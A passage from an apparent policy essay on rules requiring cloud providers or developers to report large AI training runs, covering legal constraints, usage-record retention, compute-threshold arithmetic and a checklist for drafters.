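If the developer must report its own run, the Stored Communications Act no longer restricts the government's access, and the government can no longer rely on *Miller*. The developer can itself object to each question, but only under the *Morton Salt* test, which is lenient toward the government.

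Under the draft on GovInfo, a training run of about four months could require ten quarterly filings, as well as answers to Commerce's questions. If the developer had planned the run by January 15, 2027, it would have to notify Commerce that day, because the notice covers plans for the next six months. Commerce could then send questions, with answers due in mid-February, before training began. The developer would file again in April and July. If it trained no other large model, it would then confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report, sending the last email on April 15, 2029.

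Commerce could require a developer to complete an unfinished answer within 14 days and to clarify an answer within seven. The developer could ask for more time only for clarifications.

The main disadvantage is that Commerce may never hear about a run that the developer decides not to report, unless the provider keeps some record of it.

### A short-lived record for detecting large runs

A provider has to add up large customers' usage before it can report them, so a threshold rule still requires some record keeping. Under a mixed design, the provider would store only 12 monthly usage totals for each large customer and delete the oldest total each month. According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the billing data behind these totals.

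The provider wouldn't need these totals for all 50,000 customers. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, a customer would need about 3,200 chips running at full speed all year to reach 10^26 operations. At the slower speed in this example, it would need about 7,900. The provider could safely ignore anyone who never rented 3,000 chips at once, which would exclude almost every customer. The rule should set this minimum in operations per second, because newer chips will be faster.

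It should also say how to convert chip-hours into operations. If the provider assumed the chips ran at maximum speed, it would report the company after 46 days instead of 116. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s about 90 days. Using that rate for these 25,000 chips, the provider wouldn't report the company until day 216. The draft on GovInfo counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and counting the pair as one would double the time needed to cross the threshold.

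A provider could wait to verify a customer's identity until that customer's usage reached half the threshold, on day 58 in this example, so it wouldn't need to collect everyone's passport. It would then have another 58 days to finish the check before a report might be due.

The company could still avoid a report by splitting the run between two providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the speed available to a customer as well as the customer's total operations. A cluster performing 10^19 operations a second is fast enough to suggest a very large run, even if the customer leaves early. Commerce's 2024 threshold for clusters wouldn't have covered this cluster, because the cluster's maximum speed of 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second is a quarter of the threshold. A lower speed threshold would detect more evasion but would also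 cover more customers who were only running finished models.

Officials could still seek the monthly totals with a court order, or tell the provider to preserve them before it deleted them. But the provider would keep no extra file on most customers, and would normally delete the other customers' totals after a year.

The rule shouldn't require providers to look any further for large runs. The Department of Commerce's proposed certification would have made each provider describe the tools it used to detect them. A provider that had only billing totals to describe might have responded by inspecting workloads.

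### A checklist for drafters

1. Decide who reports. If the answer depends on what is in the training data, choose the developer.
2. If the provider reports, get an exception from Congress that names sections 2702 and 2703 of the Stored Communications Act.
3. Define the threshold completely, including the time period, the method for counting operations and whether fine-tuning counts. Set a date for reviewing it.
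4. List every field in the report. Leave out login histories, job logs and customer content.
5. Limit detection records to monthly totals for large customers, and require deletion after 12 months.
6. Let the company that receives a demand object to a neutral reviewer before any penalty begins.
7. Make the provider tell the customer when it files a report.
8. Require legal process for anything beyond the report, so that an informal request is never enough.
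9. Put limits on other agencies' access in the statute, with a log of every search and a deletion date.
10. Ask a few providers how many customers the rule would cover now and in three years. If the number rises from three to 5,000, raise the threshold before publishing the rule.
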